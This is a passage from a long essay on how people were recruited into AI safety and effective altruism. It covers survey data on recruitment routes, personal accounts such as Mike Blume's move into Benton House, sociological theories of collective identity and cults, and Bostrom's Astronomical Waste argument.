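| Individuals, through direct contact | Not listed | About 30% |
| Books, blogs and other writings | 20–30% | About 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | About 10% |

The right-hand column is less reliable because it comes from the open question alone. It is more useful for testing the network models, though, because individuals and groups together received well over twice as much credit in it as writings did. The large share for organisations is hard to interpret. Credit for 80,000 Hours might reflect reading its website alone or having a long call with one of its advisers. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's conferences, where the whole purpose is to meet people, and it received most of its points for them.

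The answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. It ranked first or second among influences when respondents saw it on a list, but 13th or 15th when they thought of influences themselves. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth named an organisation, piece of writing or meeting place as one of the most important influences on their lives, then ranked something else above it once they saw the list. Rose suspects that some people unconsciously answered the easier question of whether they liked the organisation. Open Philanthropy recommends giving the four measures roughly equal weight, which seems sensible since none is clearly better.

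The influences that did well on most measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and student groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Three writers had influenced these people about as much as whole organisations had. No item received more than 10% of the points. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a handful of efforts would prove more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but the top item on the list was about 40 times as influential as the bottom one. People seem to have come in by many routes, most of which mattered to only a few of them.

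### Groups at four universities

In the open question, respondents named effective altruism groups far more often than any other item on the list of 34. Open Philanthropy counted 66 groups. Student groups received 64% of the points given to all groups, or 76% after weighting. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% after weighting.

Part of that concentration reflects who was in the sample. The advisers tended to know people from famous universities, and Oxford had FHI as well as a student group. The four leading groups were also older than many others, some of which began in 2016 or later. The figures don't show that Harvard students were easier to persuade than students at a state university with an equally good group.

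A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that running one had drawn them further into the ideas, much as Munson's anti-abortion activists became more convinced by taking part. But the founders were already interested enough to start a group before there was one to join, so their answers are better evidence about what deepens commitment than about how outsiders come in.

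### The wider movement

The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is much larger and open to anyone in effective altruism, but most of its respondents do not work on AI. In the *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 people answered the question about where they first heard of the movement. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* had more than 3,500 respondents, and the survey ran again in 2024.

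| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heard from a personal contact | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| First heard from 80,000 Hours | 13% | 14% | 16% |
| First heard from a book, article or blog post | 9% | 13% | 13% |
| Personal contact was important for getting involved | 35% | 44% | 45% |
| 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved | About 50% | 58% | 59% |

Comparing how people first heard of the movement with what got them involved can't test the network models' prediction that personal contact matters more for getting involved, because the two survey questions worked differently. People could choose only one source for first hearing of the movement but as many as they liked for getting involved, and they chose an average of 3.3 in 2020 and 3.7 in 2022. Personal contact was chosen about twice as often for getting involved, but it received about 11% of all the choices in 2020 and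 12% in 2022, which is less than its share of first contacts. That lower share doesn't refute the prediction, because people also meet through local groups and conferences, which were separate options.

In 2024, 61% of highly engaged respondents said personal contact had been important for getting involved, compared with 27% of less engaged respondents. The groups differed much less in how many first heard of the ideas through personal contact (20% against 16%). This suggests that personal ties matter more for acting on the ideas than for discovering them. However, highly engaged people tend to choose more options in general, and the gap for books was proportionally almost as large (36% against 18%). People who spend years in a movement also get to know its members, whatever first drew them in.

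A reader of the 2022 results also objected that it was partly circular to find that engaged people value conferences, because the survey's definition of high engagement mentions attending one. One of the researchers replied that the same pattern appears for personal contact, which is not part of the definition. The researcher added that more respondents had read a book about effective altruism than had attended a group, yet respondents credited groups considerably more often than books with getting them involved. This comparison is probably the best evidence in the EA Surveys that meeting people has an effect beyond that of reading alone.

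A quarter of the 2020 respondents reached the survey through an 80,000 Hours link, so the figures for 80,000 Hours need a small correction. Excluding all of these respondents overcorrects, but even then its share of first contacts only falls from 13% to about 8%, and it remains one of the two most common sources.

Routes into the movement changed over time, as Lewis found in new religions. LessWrong had introduced 39% of respondents to the movement in the 2014 survey and fewer than 10% a decade later, while the share introduced by student and local groups rose from about 3% in 2015 to 8%. Some of this change could be due to people dropping out or no longer taking the survey, and LessWrong's share would have shrunk anyway as other routes opened. But the change is large and in the direction one would expect in a growing movement.

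In 2022, 30% of respondents who did not describe themselves as men had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, compared with 18% of men. Men were more likely to have first heard of it through LessWrong, a podcast or something they had read. A community that recruits mainly through long technical blog posts will probably have a higher proportion of men than one that recruits through friends, although the survey can't separate the effect of the route from the tastes of the people who took it.

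### Readers who went on to act

Joining effective altruism did not necessarily mean worrying about AI. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of respondents had changed the cause they thought most important since joining, and 54% of those had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. About 23% of all respondents had therefore made that shift after joining. This fits the finding that people often take part in a movement before they adopt its beliefs. The figure does not show whether friends or arguments changed their minds, and the two may be hard to separate in a movement whose members often debate with each other.

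By the time of the 2020 Open Philanthropy survey, 155 of the 217 respondents had had some contact with a local or student group. Even if all 79 people with a personal introduction were among them, that leaves 76 people in contact with a group out of the 138 who had no such introduction. So at least 55% of the people who came in without a friend's help had met other members by then, and the true share is probably higher. Some of them must have first discovered the ideas at a group event. The survey also doesn't record whether the others met members before or after they decided to change careers, and the network models depend on that order.

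Individual histories can show the order of events. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), collects accounts from people who now work in the field. The grantmaker admits to cherry-picking them and wrote the essay to encourage more recruitment, so they illustrate possible paths into the field but not how common those paths are.

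Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and found LessWrong through it. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* he recalls that years later, as a student at Cambridge, he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". By then he had made friends through the university's effective altruism group. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could explore the field without being sure of it, and put him in touch with people who worked in it, some of whom he already knew but had not thought to approach. He then turned down a trading firm's offer and spent a year on research internships, which showed him that AI safety was a realistic career.

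Max Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he did not know that anyone was working on making it safe until people he met at Harvard told him. He was in much the same position as the sympathisers near Three Mile Island who had never heard of the local campaign, and a well-placed article could presumably have informed him too. But his next steps required meeting people. At a retreat in 2022 he met someone who offered him a job teaching on a machine-learning course, and he stayed in the Bay Area for six weeks instead of three days.

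Both men held something like the belief before they met people in the community. Those people then provided practical help: the news that such jobs existed, an introduction, an offer, and some confidence that an ordinary student could do the work. Friendship played a smaller role here than in Lofland and Stark's model, where it often came before belief.

Friends may also have led people to enter the field sooner. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before university. She became interested in AI safety by arguing with friends in Oxford's effective altruism group, and guesses that they made her take it seriously about six months sooner. If that is typical, many people who credit their friends would have joined the field anyway. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives friendship more weight.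 He had feared superintelligence from an early age, made most of his close friends in a Harvard reading group on AI safety, and thinks he probably needed to be among people who planned careers in the field to consider one himself.

Money also mattered. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He took degrees that would prepare him for AI safety research, but began doing it only in 2022, when he received a grant. He says the grant addressed his worries that the move was financially irresponsible, and encouraged him because someone else had bet on him.

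### What put people off

Personal contact repelled some people too. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked which influences had harmed respondents' involvement, and 13% named personal contact, more than any other listed influence. Another 10% named 80,000 Hours, while 58% chose none of the options. The most popular influences probably drew the most complaints because more people had encountered them. But personal contact was also the only influence that most respondents said had affected, in either direction, how likely they were to stay over the past year. This matters for the network models, which tend to assume that having a friend inside a movement draws people in.

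In the survey, 540 people answered a question about what they disliked in effective altruism. They most often mentioned elitism, a lack of diversity, and a lack of interest in the causes the movement ranked highest. Highly engaged respondents were more likely than others to name personal contact, LessWrong and the movement's online forum as negative influences, presumably in part because they had seen more of all three.

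Open Philanthropy's respondents also had mixed feelings about the Rationalist community. Open Philanthropy classed ten of the 34 influences on its list as rationalist or close to it. Respondents more often reported negative feelings about these than about the others, and more often said these had hindered them. There were exceptions, and some of the unpopular influences still did well overall. Yudkowsky's writings were among the most helpful on the list, with LessWrong and CFAR not far behind. Even the respondents who disliked this side of the community had stayed close enough for Open Philanthropy to invite them, and readers who disliked it more strongly had probably left long before.

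### Surveys since 2020

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey of 329 people in 2023. It mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, the last years of the early period. When respondents named their four most important influences without a list to prompt them, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% an effective altruism conference. Another 11% named Yudkowsky's writing, about twice as many as named any other author. Student groups had become the most common answer, but the Sequences and the fan fiction were evidently still bringing people in more than ten years after he began them. Open Philanthropy found some of the respondents through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure, which would have raised those organisations' scores.

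More recent research on AI safety workers mostly covers other questions. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports what the heads of leading organisations want from applicants. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about much the same thing. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, thirteen people who entered the field in mid-career, with an average of 15 years' experience elsewhere, said it was the most complicated career change they had ever made. Students like Nanda had internships to ease them in.

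A 2025 survey of 123 former MATS participants comes closer to the question. It asked how the programme had helped them, and 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS concludes from these figures that connections and credentials matter most and that people name skill less often, although skill was mentioned most often. The conclusion is easier to defend if connections and references are counted together as social ties, but some people may have named both. All the respondents had already wanted to work in AI safety and had won a place on a competitive programme, so their answers concern what helped applicants get jobs, a much later stage than first contact with the field.

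### The people no survey reached

All this evidence comes from people who joined and stayed. Rose acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's respondents were mostly success stories, and that the survey captured very little about people who started moving towards the field and then stopped, or who might have joined under other conditions.

Surveys of people who joined give limited evidence on whether reading or friendship was more persuasive. Suppose that 10,000 strangers read an essay on AI risk and 50 of them join the field, while 500 people hear the same argument from a friend and 25 join. In a survey, the 75 new members would credit the essay twice as often as a friend, even though friends persuaded 5% of the people they spoke to and the essay persuaded only 0.5% of its readers. The real rates are unknown because nobody counted the readers who didn't join. Friendship could therefore be a far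 stronger influence, person for person, even though 64% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had no personal introduction.

Without data on people who left, the surveys also can't show whether friends were necessary. Many students must have joined an effective altruism group, made friends there, found the argument about AI convincing, and gone into medicine or banking anyway. If they had as many friends in the movement as the people who stayed, then friendship explains much less than the respondents believe. Surveying only those who stayed can also hide harm, since an influence that delighted ten people and drove away a hundred would look excellent in a survey of the ten. Open Philanthropy's respondents reported an average satisfaction with effective altruism of about 7.5 out of 10. That figure has the same problem, because the least satisfied people had the most reason to leave.

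McAdam avoided this problem by using application forms from Freedom Summer, and AI safety programmes now have similar records. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for its summer 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers. If such programmes asked applicants whom they already knew in the field, researchers could compare those who had entered it a few years later with equally qualified applicants who had not.

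## How readers became members with a shared identity

A survey can show whom people credit for their careers, but it leaves out most of what happens between reading a first essay and starting a first job. Mike Blume has given one of the fuller accounts of that period. In early 2009 he was a PhD student in particle physics at Santa Barbara, and a year later he was living in a shared house full of people who worried about AI. He described how he got there in an interview with Kaj Sotala, another resident, who published it under the name xuenay in *Travel diary, days 38-47*.

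### From a web comic to a shared house

Blume's roommate told him to read the web comic XKCD. Through the comic he found Reddit, where people were sharing links to the essays on human reasoning that Yudkowsky was then publishing on Overcoming Bias. Blume still called himself a Christian. He had already considered the arguments against his faith but had stopped thinking about them because atheism frightened him, so he found essays on self-deception very uncomfortable. He concluded that he had been fooling himself and stopped believing.

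He kept reading and recommended essays to his friends, though he knew only vaguely that Yudkowsky worked on AI. When LessWrong opened, he began posting there, mostly questions such as how to raise rationalist children and how honest to be with people who wish you ill. He became one of the site's higher-ranked writers, which he enjoyed. Then Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute passed through Santa Barbara and proposed a meetup. The next day she talked with him about existential risk. He asked his department for a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara to help with the institute's summer programme, and stayed.

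Blume belonged to LessWrong before he took up its founder's cause. By the time Salamon talked to him about AI, he had already given up his religion because of the essays and had a reputation among other readers. The converts Lofland and Stark studied usually grew fond of members before they accepted the doctrine. Blume accepted one part of LessWrong's doctrine alone at his computer, and seems to have acted on the rest only after someone he had met in person explained it to him.

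Posting on the site probably did more to make him a member than reading alone could have. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, people commonly trace the whole genre of rationalist writing to the comments on Overcoming Bias, so a reader who argued there was already taking part. Commenters also picked up the vocabulary. They "updated" when they changed their minds, and called runaway enthusiasm for an idea an "affective death spiral". Such terms save time among people who know them and show who has done the reading. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky described his usual audience as an "empirical cluster in personspace" and joked that anyone who understood the phrase knew whom he meant, which told readers who understood it that they were part of the group.

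Through meetups, readers who had known each other as usernames became acquaintances. The New York group began in April 2009, when about 15 people spent an evening with Robin Hanson, who was in the city for a conference. One of them collected addresses for a mailing list, and another promised to be at a certain place twice a month for at least two hours, regardless of who else came. By February 2011 Less Wrong NYC was teaching the Sequences to the public in a classroom on the Bowery, and *New York Less Wrong* describes later plans for Saturday meetups and monthly parties. By then members greeted each other with hugs, and their organiser said that nearly all the group's growth came from friends inviting friends rather than from new readers of the blog. Within two years, a group that started from a blog had begun to recruit in the way the network models describe.

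Most readers presumably stopped well before that point. A software developer from Sweden, who spent five weeks with the institute in the summer of 2009, later regretted reading for so long without getting in touch. An 18-year-old who had read many of the essays and watched many videos wrote that it had never sunk in that anyone was actually working on the problem.

### What the essays and the fan fiction offered

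Some of Yudkowsky's readers moved across a state to live with his colleagues, which good writing about reasoning does not usually lead people to do. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) describes an implicit promise in his Sequences that readers could learn an art of thinking, use it to fix their lives, and join a small elite that would shape humanity's future. Brennan, a rationalist, adds that this is not true.

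In one of the earliest essays, *The Martial Art of Rationality* (2006), Yudkowsky argued that just as anyone with a working hand can learn to make a fist, anyone with a working brain may be able to learn to use it properly. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published in instalments between 2010 and 2015, shows a child doing so. Harry has been adopted by an Oxford professor and brought up on science, and at Hogwarts he and Hermione run experiments to find out which parts of a spell matter. Readers could copy his habits of mind, which made the story an unusually good advertisement for the essays.

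Learning the skill also meant joining a group. In the story, Harry persuades Draco Malfoy to test his belief that wizards of pure blood are superior. The result contradicts the belief, and Harry tells him that giving up a cherished belief has made him a scientist and a member of the "Bayesian Conspiracy", named after the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Blume had made much the same sacrifice when he gave up Christianity. The essays include a similar story, *Initiation Ceremony*, in which a secret society sets a novice a probability problem. These scenes are playful, but they would appeal strongly to a reader who had always been good at such problems and had never made friends that way.

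Readers who took the offer seriously often wondered whether they were good enough. In her December 2009 LessWrong post *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Salamon wrote that more than one brilliant person had failed to contact the Singularity Institute (SIAI) out of self-doubt, and that "that kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it". In the comments, several people blamed an old document of Yudkowsky's, which had left them thinking that the institute wanted only donors and programmers of genius. Yudkowsky agreed that it needed updating and said that Salamon could work with a wider range of people than he could. A commenter in LessWrong's *Open Thread, September 2010* thought that people in the community were unusually prone to feeling stupid when they did badly at something. This is one person's impression, but people who join a group because its members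 are clever are likely to feel this way.

Harry's part in deciding the future is the most dramatic of the three attractions. He wants to end death, and he tells Hermione about "heroic responsibility", the idea that a person who takes on a problem must make sure it gets solved, and that telling a teacher isn't enough. Brennan thinks the essays and the story both celebrated a lone hero who defies an uncaring world, and that this prepared readers badly for work that is mostly paperwork and small changes to code. Yudkowsky seems to have seen part of the problem. He said in 2011 that he had put more about hard work and practice into the story than the essays because he had learned from experience that readers needed it.

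It is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the appeal. Blume says the essays first helped him by making him honest about religion, which has little to do with saving the world. An attendee at a more recent meetup told M-A Chronicle, a student newspaper, that there was a strong sense of "trying to save the world", while another said rationalism was about 40% AI and 60% everything else. The essays could therefore keep a reader interested for years through the other 60%, and someone like Salamon could still reach that reader.

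### Benton House

The Singularity Institute had gathered 15 LessWrong readers in a big house in Santa Clara in the summer of 2009. Salamon's call turned this into a continuing programme, the Visiting Fellows. It covered room, board and, if needed, airfare, but paid no other stipend. Fellows wrote papers, improved the LessWrong wiki and worked on a website for forecasting the future of AI. The institute housed them on Benton Street until about the end of 2010. Brennan calls Benton House the first rationalist group house and says it was meant to recruit talented young rationalists.

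Blume knew that the programme was meant to recruit people. He told xuenay that it should start a large, connected community of capable people who would keep working on the problem and think of new solutions. Michael Vassar, one of the institute's leaders, compared the house to a university, and Blume agreed.

Blume took some time to find a way to contribute. He helped with an economics paper, then decided that others were much better at writing papers. He liked computers, so he took over technical support, set up a private copy of LessWrong for internal discussion, and connected people who worked off site. At first only Salamon could drive the house's one car, which had a manual gearbox. Blume learned to drive and got his licence at 24. Salamon and Rolf Nelson, who was building a start-up in the sunroom, helped him with organisation and self-discipline, which he had always found difficult.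 Nelson took him on as an intern, and Blume hoped to use that experience to get a steady programming job and pay for the food and housing of two or three full-time interns.

He liked living there. People had interesting conversations at all hours, someone usually knew about whatever he wanted to learn, and he enjoyed cooking a pot of food for ten people. The drawbacks he mentioned were unwashed dishes and daunting shopping trips. Sotala had found the lack of structure hard to adapt to at first, since residents could do more or less whatever they wanted.

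Fifteen years later, Blume gave Brennan a darker account of how he had arrived. He had been coming out of a "super depressive and dysfunctional phase", and the house greatly improved his mood. On mornings when he was tired, he would remind himself that the lightcone, the entire future of the observable universe, depended on him getting up and learning to program. He now thinks nobody can live like that forever without burning out. He works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

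The two accounts agree on the driving and the programming, which other people could have checked, so the practical benefits are fairly well established. His earlier misery is less certain. Brennan says that Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the community, whereas in 2010 Blume described himself as having been a doctoral student with a roommate and friends to whom he recommended articles. Both descriptions could be true of different months. But the Buddhists Snow studied judged their old lives more harshly after conversion, and Blume may have done the same. The 2010 account has its own bias, because he gave it to a housemate for a public blog while the institute was feeding him.

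Brennan argues that the house worked because Blume's housemates turned his idealism towards real skills, which made him more stable. That seems at least partly right. Blume could fail at a paper or succeed at a computer network, and he could tell the difference. Another former resident remembered writing LessWrong posts, helping someone immigrate, and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. One of Brennan's interviewees thought that the early community had been kinder to struggling newcomers because it was small, and that its members later preferred the company of people who had already dealt with their problems. Brennan was not sure, and pointed out that the early community had its failures too.

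Rationalist houses later appeared in New York and Boston, according to *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno Religion* (2025). The later houses did not all go as well. The founder of one in Manchester, in an update to *The Craft and the Community*, reports that residents left unannounced owing about £3,000 in rent and bills, and concludes that the project is doomed. Living near people who had read the same essays didn't guarantee friendship either. *The SF Bay Area* recommends moving to a particular street in Berkeley where rationalists were gathering, but also quotes someone who says that everyone seems "lonely and sad".

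### Identity, fusion and the cultic milieu

*Collective Identity and Social Movements* (2001), a research review by the sociologists Francesca Polletta and James Jasper, defines collective identity as a person's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a broader community, category, practice or institution. More simply, it is a sense of belonging to a group that shares aims and a fate. People can feel this about a group they mostly imagine, and it brings warm feelings towards the other members. It differs from agreeing with a set of beliefs, since someone can accept every argument in the Sequences and feel nothing for the other people who do.

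The idea helps explain why Salamon's conversation with Blume worked. She was nearly a stranger, but he met her as a fellow member of LessWrong, so she already had some of the trust that Lofland and Stark's missionaries had to earn through months of friendship. The idea doesn't explain why he left his PhD when many other people who felt as attached to LessWrong kept their jobs. Polletta and Jasper warn against using identity to explain whatever other explanations can't. They also point out that people often develop an identity by taking part in a movement, and Blume's surely grew once he was running the house's network.

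The blogger Scott Alexander describes the feeling in *Nerds Can Be Bees, Too* (2014). He recalls hating school pep rallies, prayer and patriotism, and concluding that he lacked whatever lets other people lose themselves in a group. He then noticed that he and his teenage friends would spend sleepless nights defending the honour of their "micronations", invented countries with a handful of citizens. He decided that he had been offered the wrong groups. The rationalist community, where he prayed during a ritual, was one of only two groups that had ever felt like his own.

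Alexander had met hardly any of his fellow micronationalists in person, and told a reader that belonging to a group did not require physical proximity. Two commenters at least partly disagreed. One considered the blog's readers a group of sorts but strongly denied that online groups met all the same needs as in-person ones, and the other found groups more satisfying when they also met offline. Perhaps people can acquire an identity online but need to meet in person to get the kind of practical help that Blume got.

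Psychologists have a stronger concept, identity fusion, which William Swann, Ángel Gómez and colleagues developed from 2009 onward. A fused person keeps a strong personal self while also feeling at one with the group, so the group's fate feels personal. Older theories held that people temporarily set their personal selves aside when they think of themselves as group members. To measure fusion, the researchers show people a series of pictures in which a small circle, representing the self, increasingly overlaps a large one, representing the group. They count people as fused if they choose the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one.

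In *Dying and Killing for One's Group* (2010), Swann and colleagues gave Spaniards versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about a runaway vehicle. Fused participants were more willing than others to say they would jump to their deaths in front of the trolley to save fellow Spaniards. They were also more willing to say this about saving other Europeans, but not Americans. In separate experiments, the team had people exercise to raise their heart rates. Everyone became more energetic, but only the fused participants put the extra energy into their group, for example by racing harder in a computer game with a figure that had the group's name.

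These results are consistent, but participants gave up nothing by saying they would die under a trolley, and very little by racing a figure on a screen. The experimenters also sorted people by how fused they already were, so the fused participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. A later study looked at Libyan revolutionaries, whose situation was closer to real sacrifice. Front-line fighters were more likely than people in supporting roles to feel closer to their battalion than to their own families. But combat may have fused the fighters, or the most fused may have volunteered for the front.

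Blume's thought on waking sounds like fusion, since he treated his private struggle to get out of bed as the group's business and the group's aim as a reason to get up. But nobody gave the residents of Benton House the circles test. For the cause, Blume learned to drive and to program, and later gave money, which an ordinary wish not to let down his friends would explain just as well. Fusion would better explain members who damaged their health or broke the law for a group. Most members did neither, so it probably fits only a minority.

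The British sociologist Colin Campbell's idea of the "cultic milieu" helps to explain where the readers came from. Campbell noticed in 1972 that most cults were short-lived, yet new ones kept appearing. He used "cult" to mean a loose group with unorthodox beliefs, whether or not it harmed anyone. He argued that cults grew out of a permanent underground, the cultic milieu, where people shared unorthodox ideas through magazines, lectures and small societies. A person interested in one rejected idea soon heard about others, and many people were seekers who moved from group to group.

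Yudkowsky's readers had their own milieu. He described them as atheists, libertarians, science-fiction fans, programmers and early adopters of technology, and said these were largely the same people. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) places LessWrong among many hubs in a wider online culture that discusses runaway AI. Blume passed through two other parts of that culture, XKCD and Reddit, before he reached Overcoming Bias. In a sense, he was half recruited before he had heard of Yudkowsky, and in that respect he resembled the UFO group's recruits.

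On the Clearer Thinking podcast *Cults and Social Needs* (2021), the theology student Alice Mottola quotes a theorist's view that a charismatic figure "catalyzes latent solidarities". Such a figure puts into words what scattered people already value and gives them something to do about it. This fairly describes Yudkowsky's effect on these readers, though Brennan says Yudkowsky has mostly kept away from organising the community. Campbell's idea fits less well in one respect, because his seekers tended to tolerate each other's beliefs, while LessWrong's regulars were quick to tell people that their beliefs were false.

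### Yudkowsky's own theory of group loyalty

The community had thought about these dangers early. Yudkowsky published *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* in December 2007, more than a year before LessWrong existed. He argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards treating insiders as good and outsiders as bad, whether or not the goal is worthwhile, because its members are human. He compared resisting this drift to keeping a house cool in summer, which requires running the air conditioner all the time, and said that calling the cause "rationality" helps no more than putting a "Cold!" sign on the house. He wanted people to ask how cultish a group was, and in which respects, rather than whether it was a cult.

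One reader noted that if cultishness resembled entropy, as Yudkowsky claimed, there would have to be more ways for a group to be cultish than to be sane, and he had given no reason to think so. Another suggested that a group which claims to be rational has at least accepted a public standard that critics can hold it to. A third replied that such a group could redefine rationality to exclude the critics' methods. The essay contains no data, so it is best read as a sensible warning.

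By March 2009 Yudkowsky was worried about the opposite failure. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* he described an online fundraising appeal for a charity, which the book version identifies as MIRI. People immediately began posting on the mailing lists why they weren't giving. Others did give, but none of them told the lists, so each donor saw only objections and could easily have thought that nobody else had given. At Yudkowsky's childhood synagogue, by contrast, members called out their pledges from their seats, which encouraged others to give.

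He blamed a culture in which people disagree to show how clever they are, and embarrassment about strong feelings. He asked readers to imagine a conference where one questioner after another praised the talk as brilliant, and expected them to find this horrifying. Groups that hear only dissent are irrational, he argued, as are groups that hear only agreement. He proposed lessons in agreeing as well as disagreeing, and even practice at wearing a uniform.

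In Polletta and Jasper's terms, the donors had little collective identity because they shared an aim but could not see one another. Yudkowsky's remedy was to make supporters visible. This reading of one appeal is plausible, but the donors may simply have been private people, and nobody tried the appeal both ways to compare. The remedy also asked supporters to form something like an in-group, which is in tension with the earlier essay, where he wrote that people can use probability theory but can't join it as an in-group.

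In 2011, the New York group reported that several members had ended old relationships and some had begun new ones with each other. A reader responded with "Cult alert". Yudkowsky answered that he was tired of hearing the word whenever rationalists tried to coordinate even as well as a model railway club. His objection to the word was reasonable, but by his own earlier standard he would have done better to ask how much pressure members had felt to leave their partners.

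### Who felt less at home

The New York group was almost entirely male until the autumn of 2010. Its organiser thought a balanced group was more fun for everyone and urged other groups to work hard to find interested women. A woman in the group said a friend had invited her, and she advised groups in other cities to invite women the same way. Her account fits the finding that women in effective altruism more often arrive through people they know.

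Some women objected to how men on LessWrong wrote about them, especially to the site's interest in "pickup", a set of methods for attracting women. The subject came up even under Salamon's call for fellows, where she advised applicants to learn social skills and named the pickup community as one place to do it. A reader asked where else one could go. One attendee had seen men "swarming" around each woman at meetups, another admitted to routinely taking part, and several had never seen it happen. One woman wrote that she had not noticed LessWrong alienating women. These comments show that the problem existed, but not how many women left because of it. Some women also made their own arrangements. A counsellor in Berkeley offered her spare room to rationalist women who wanted to visit, and *Berkeley visit report* is by a woman who stayed with her.

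Age and family mattered too. Under Alexander's essay, a reader complained that advice of this kind assumed an audience of young, childless people who could easily move. The reader described a single parent in the suburbs who could not quit a job to look for like-minded friends. Another reader agreed and said that a disability had much the same effect. Others had no taste for the community. One expected to cringe at its winter solstice celebration and suspected that he really was missing the switch that Alexander had found in himself.

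Some outside critics see a deeper kind of exclusion. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, describes the field as an insular community with its own terms and sources of knowledge. It draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the field's intellectual roots to a second wave of eugenics through transhumanism and related movements. Members would strongly dispute that history, and a movement's ancestry is poor evidence of what its members now believe. But the complaint about insularity doesn't depend on it. The vocabulary that gave Yudkowsky's readers a sense of belonging would also have made other people feel out of place. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but also risked leaving everyone with the same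 opinions.

### A cause or an identity

Some people in effective altruism concluded that AI safety should be a cause people work on and nothing more. They argued that a machine-learning researcher who accepts the risk does not need to join a community with views on animal welfare and charity, and that it would be better to teach such people about the problem directly. People who make a movement part of their identity may also stop listening to outsiders, and a field that recruits at social events will select for those who enjoy the company. Many people had already settled on something in between. *Rationalist community* lists labels such as "rationalist-adjacent" for those who keep some distance from the main group.

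Others replied that people become attached to whatever they work on, so a new AI safety community would soon replace any that disappeared. They also argued that newcomers need social permission to take a strange idea seriously, and that someone who considers it alone will usually drop it. Blume's history supports them, as does the regret of the Swedish developer, who returned to the house that autumn and seems to have found a programming job nearby. Salamon had noticed that people made much better decisions about how to help when they talked them over with others. She was recruiting at the time, but she had also talked to more of these people than almost anyone.

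None of this shows that isolated people rarely persist, because the isolated people who kept working are the least likely to appear in anyone's account. It also doesn't separate two things a newcomer might need, colleagues and an identity. The philosophers at FHI had colleagues, an office and an academic profession, and could work on existential risk for years without calling themselves rationalists. Hardly anyone else had that choice in 2009, when the field had few paid posts. A physicist who wanted to discuss AI risk socially more or less had to join the community of people who had read the Sequences. A graduate who joins a government institute or a company's safety team today has colleagues from the first day, and can spend time outside work with friends who have never heard of Yudkowsky.

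## How existential stakes raise the pull of the work

The AI safety community gave its members friends, an identity and an argument for why their careers mattered. A choir or a chess club can provide the first two, but hardly anyone leaves a physics degree to join one. In outline, the argument was that an existential catastrophe would be a vast loss, few people were trying to prevent it, and time was short, so one more able person would matter a great deal.

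### From a vast loss to a personal demand

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known version of the first step. Bostrom counted about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and supposed that each could support about 10 billion people, for a total of 10²³ people alive at once. If humanity settled those stars a century late, a whole generation of that size would never live, a loss of more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

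Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total welfare, should put safety far ahead of developing technology quickly. He shortened the utilitarian's whole duty to "Minimize existential risk!" People today could speed up or slow down the settlement of galaxies by decades at most, which is little compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. Raising the chance of a billion-year future by one percentage point adds 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years, in expectation.

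The argument assumes that welfare can be added up across people, that a life in the distant future counts about as much as one today, and that creating a happy person is a good comparable to saving one. Bostrom thought the conclusion would survive some weakening of the first two assumptions, but the third matters more. If someone cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, he supposed, the loss from extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. He put that in the same range as world poverty and disease, very important but not overriding. He then suggested there was at least a 1% chance that some people then alive would live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies. Someone persuaded by that would also want new technology to arrive before they died, so it is a weaker reason for putting safety first.

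Later writers kept Bostrom's conclusion but changed the meaning of his title phrase, "astronomical waste". According to an effective altruism reference entry, *Astronomical waste*, they usually mean the loss of the whole future, whereas he meant the value lost through delay.

The small size of the field and forecasts that superintelligence was near gave individual readers a reason to change jobs that Bostrom's article did not provide. The field had at most 30 researchers in 2015 and about 400 people in 2022, so a newcomer could expect to add noticeably to the total effort. Anyone who expected superintelligence within a few decades could not leave the problem to the next generation. Career advice made the link to job choice explicit. 80,000 Hours, named for the length of a career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years), steered people towards large problems that few others were working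 on. In a 2009 call for fellows, Salamon had already told hesitant readers that their timidity destroyed the world.

### One life per hundred hours

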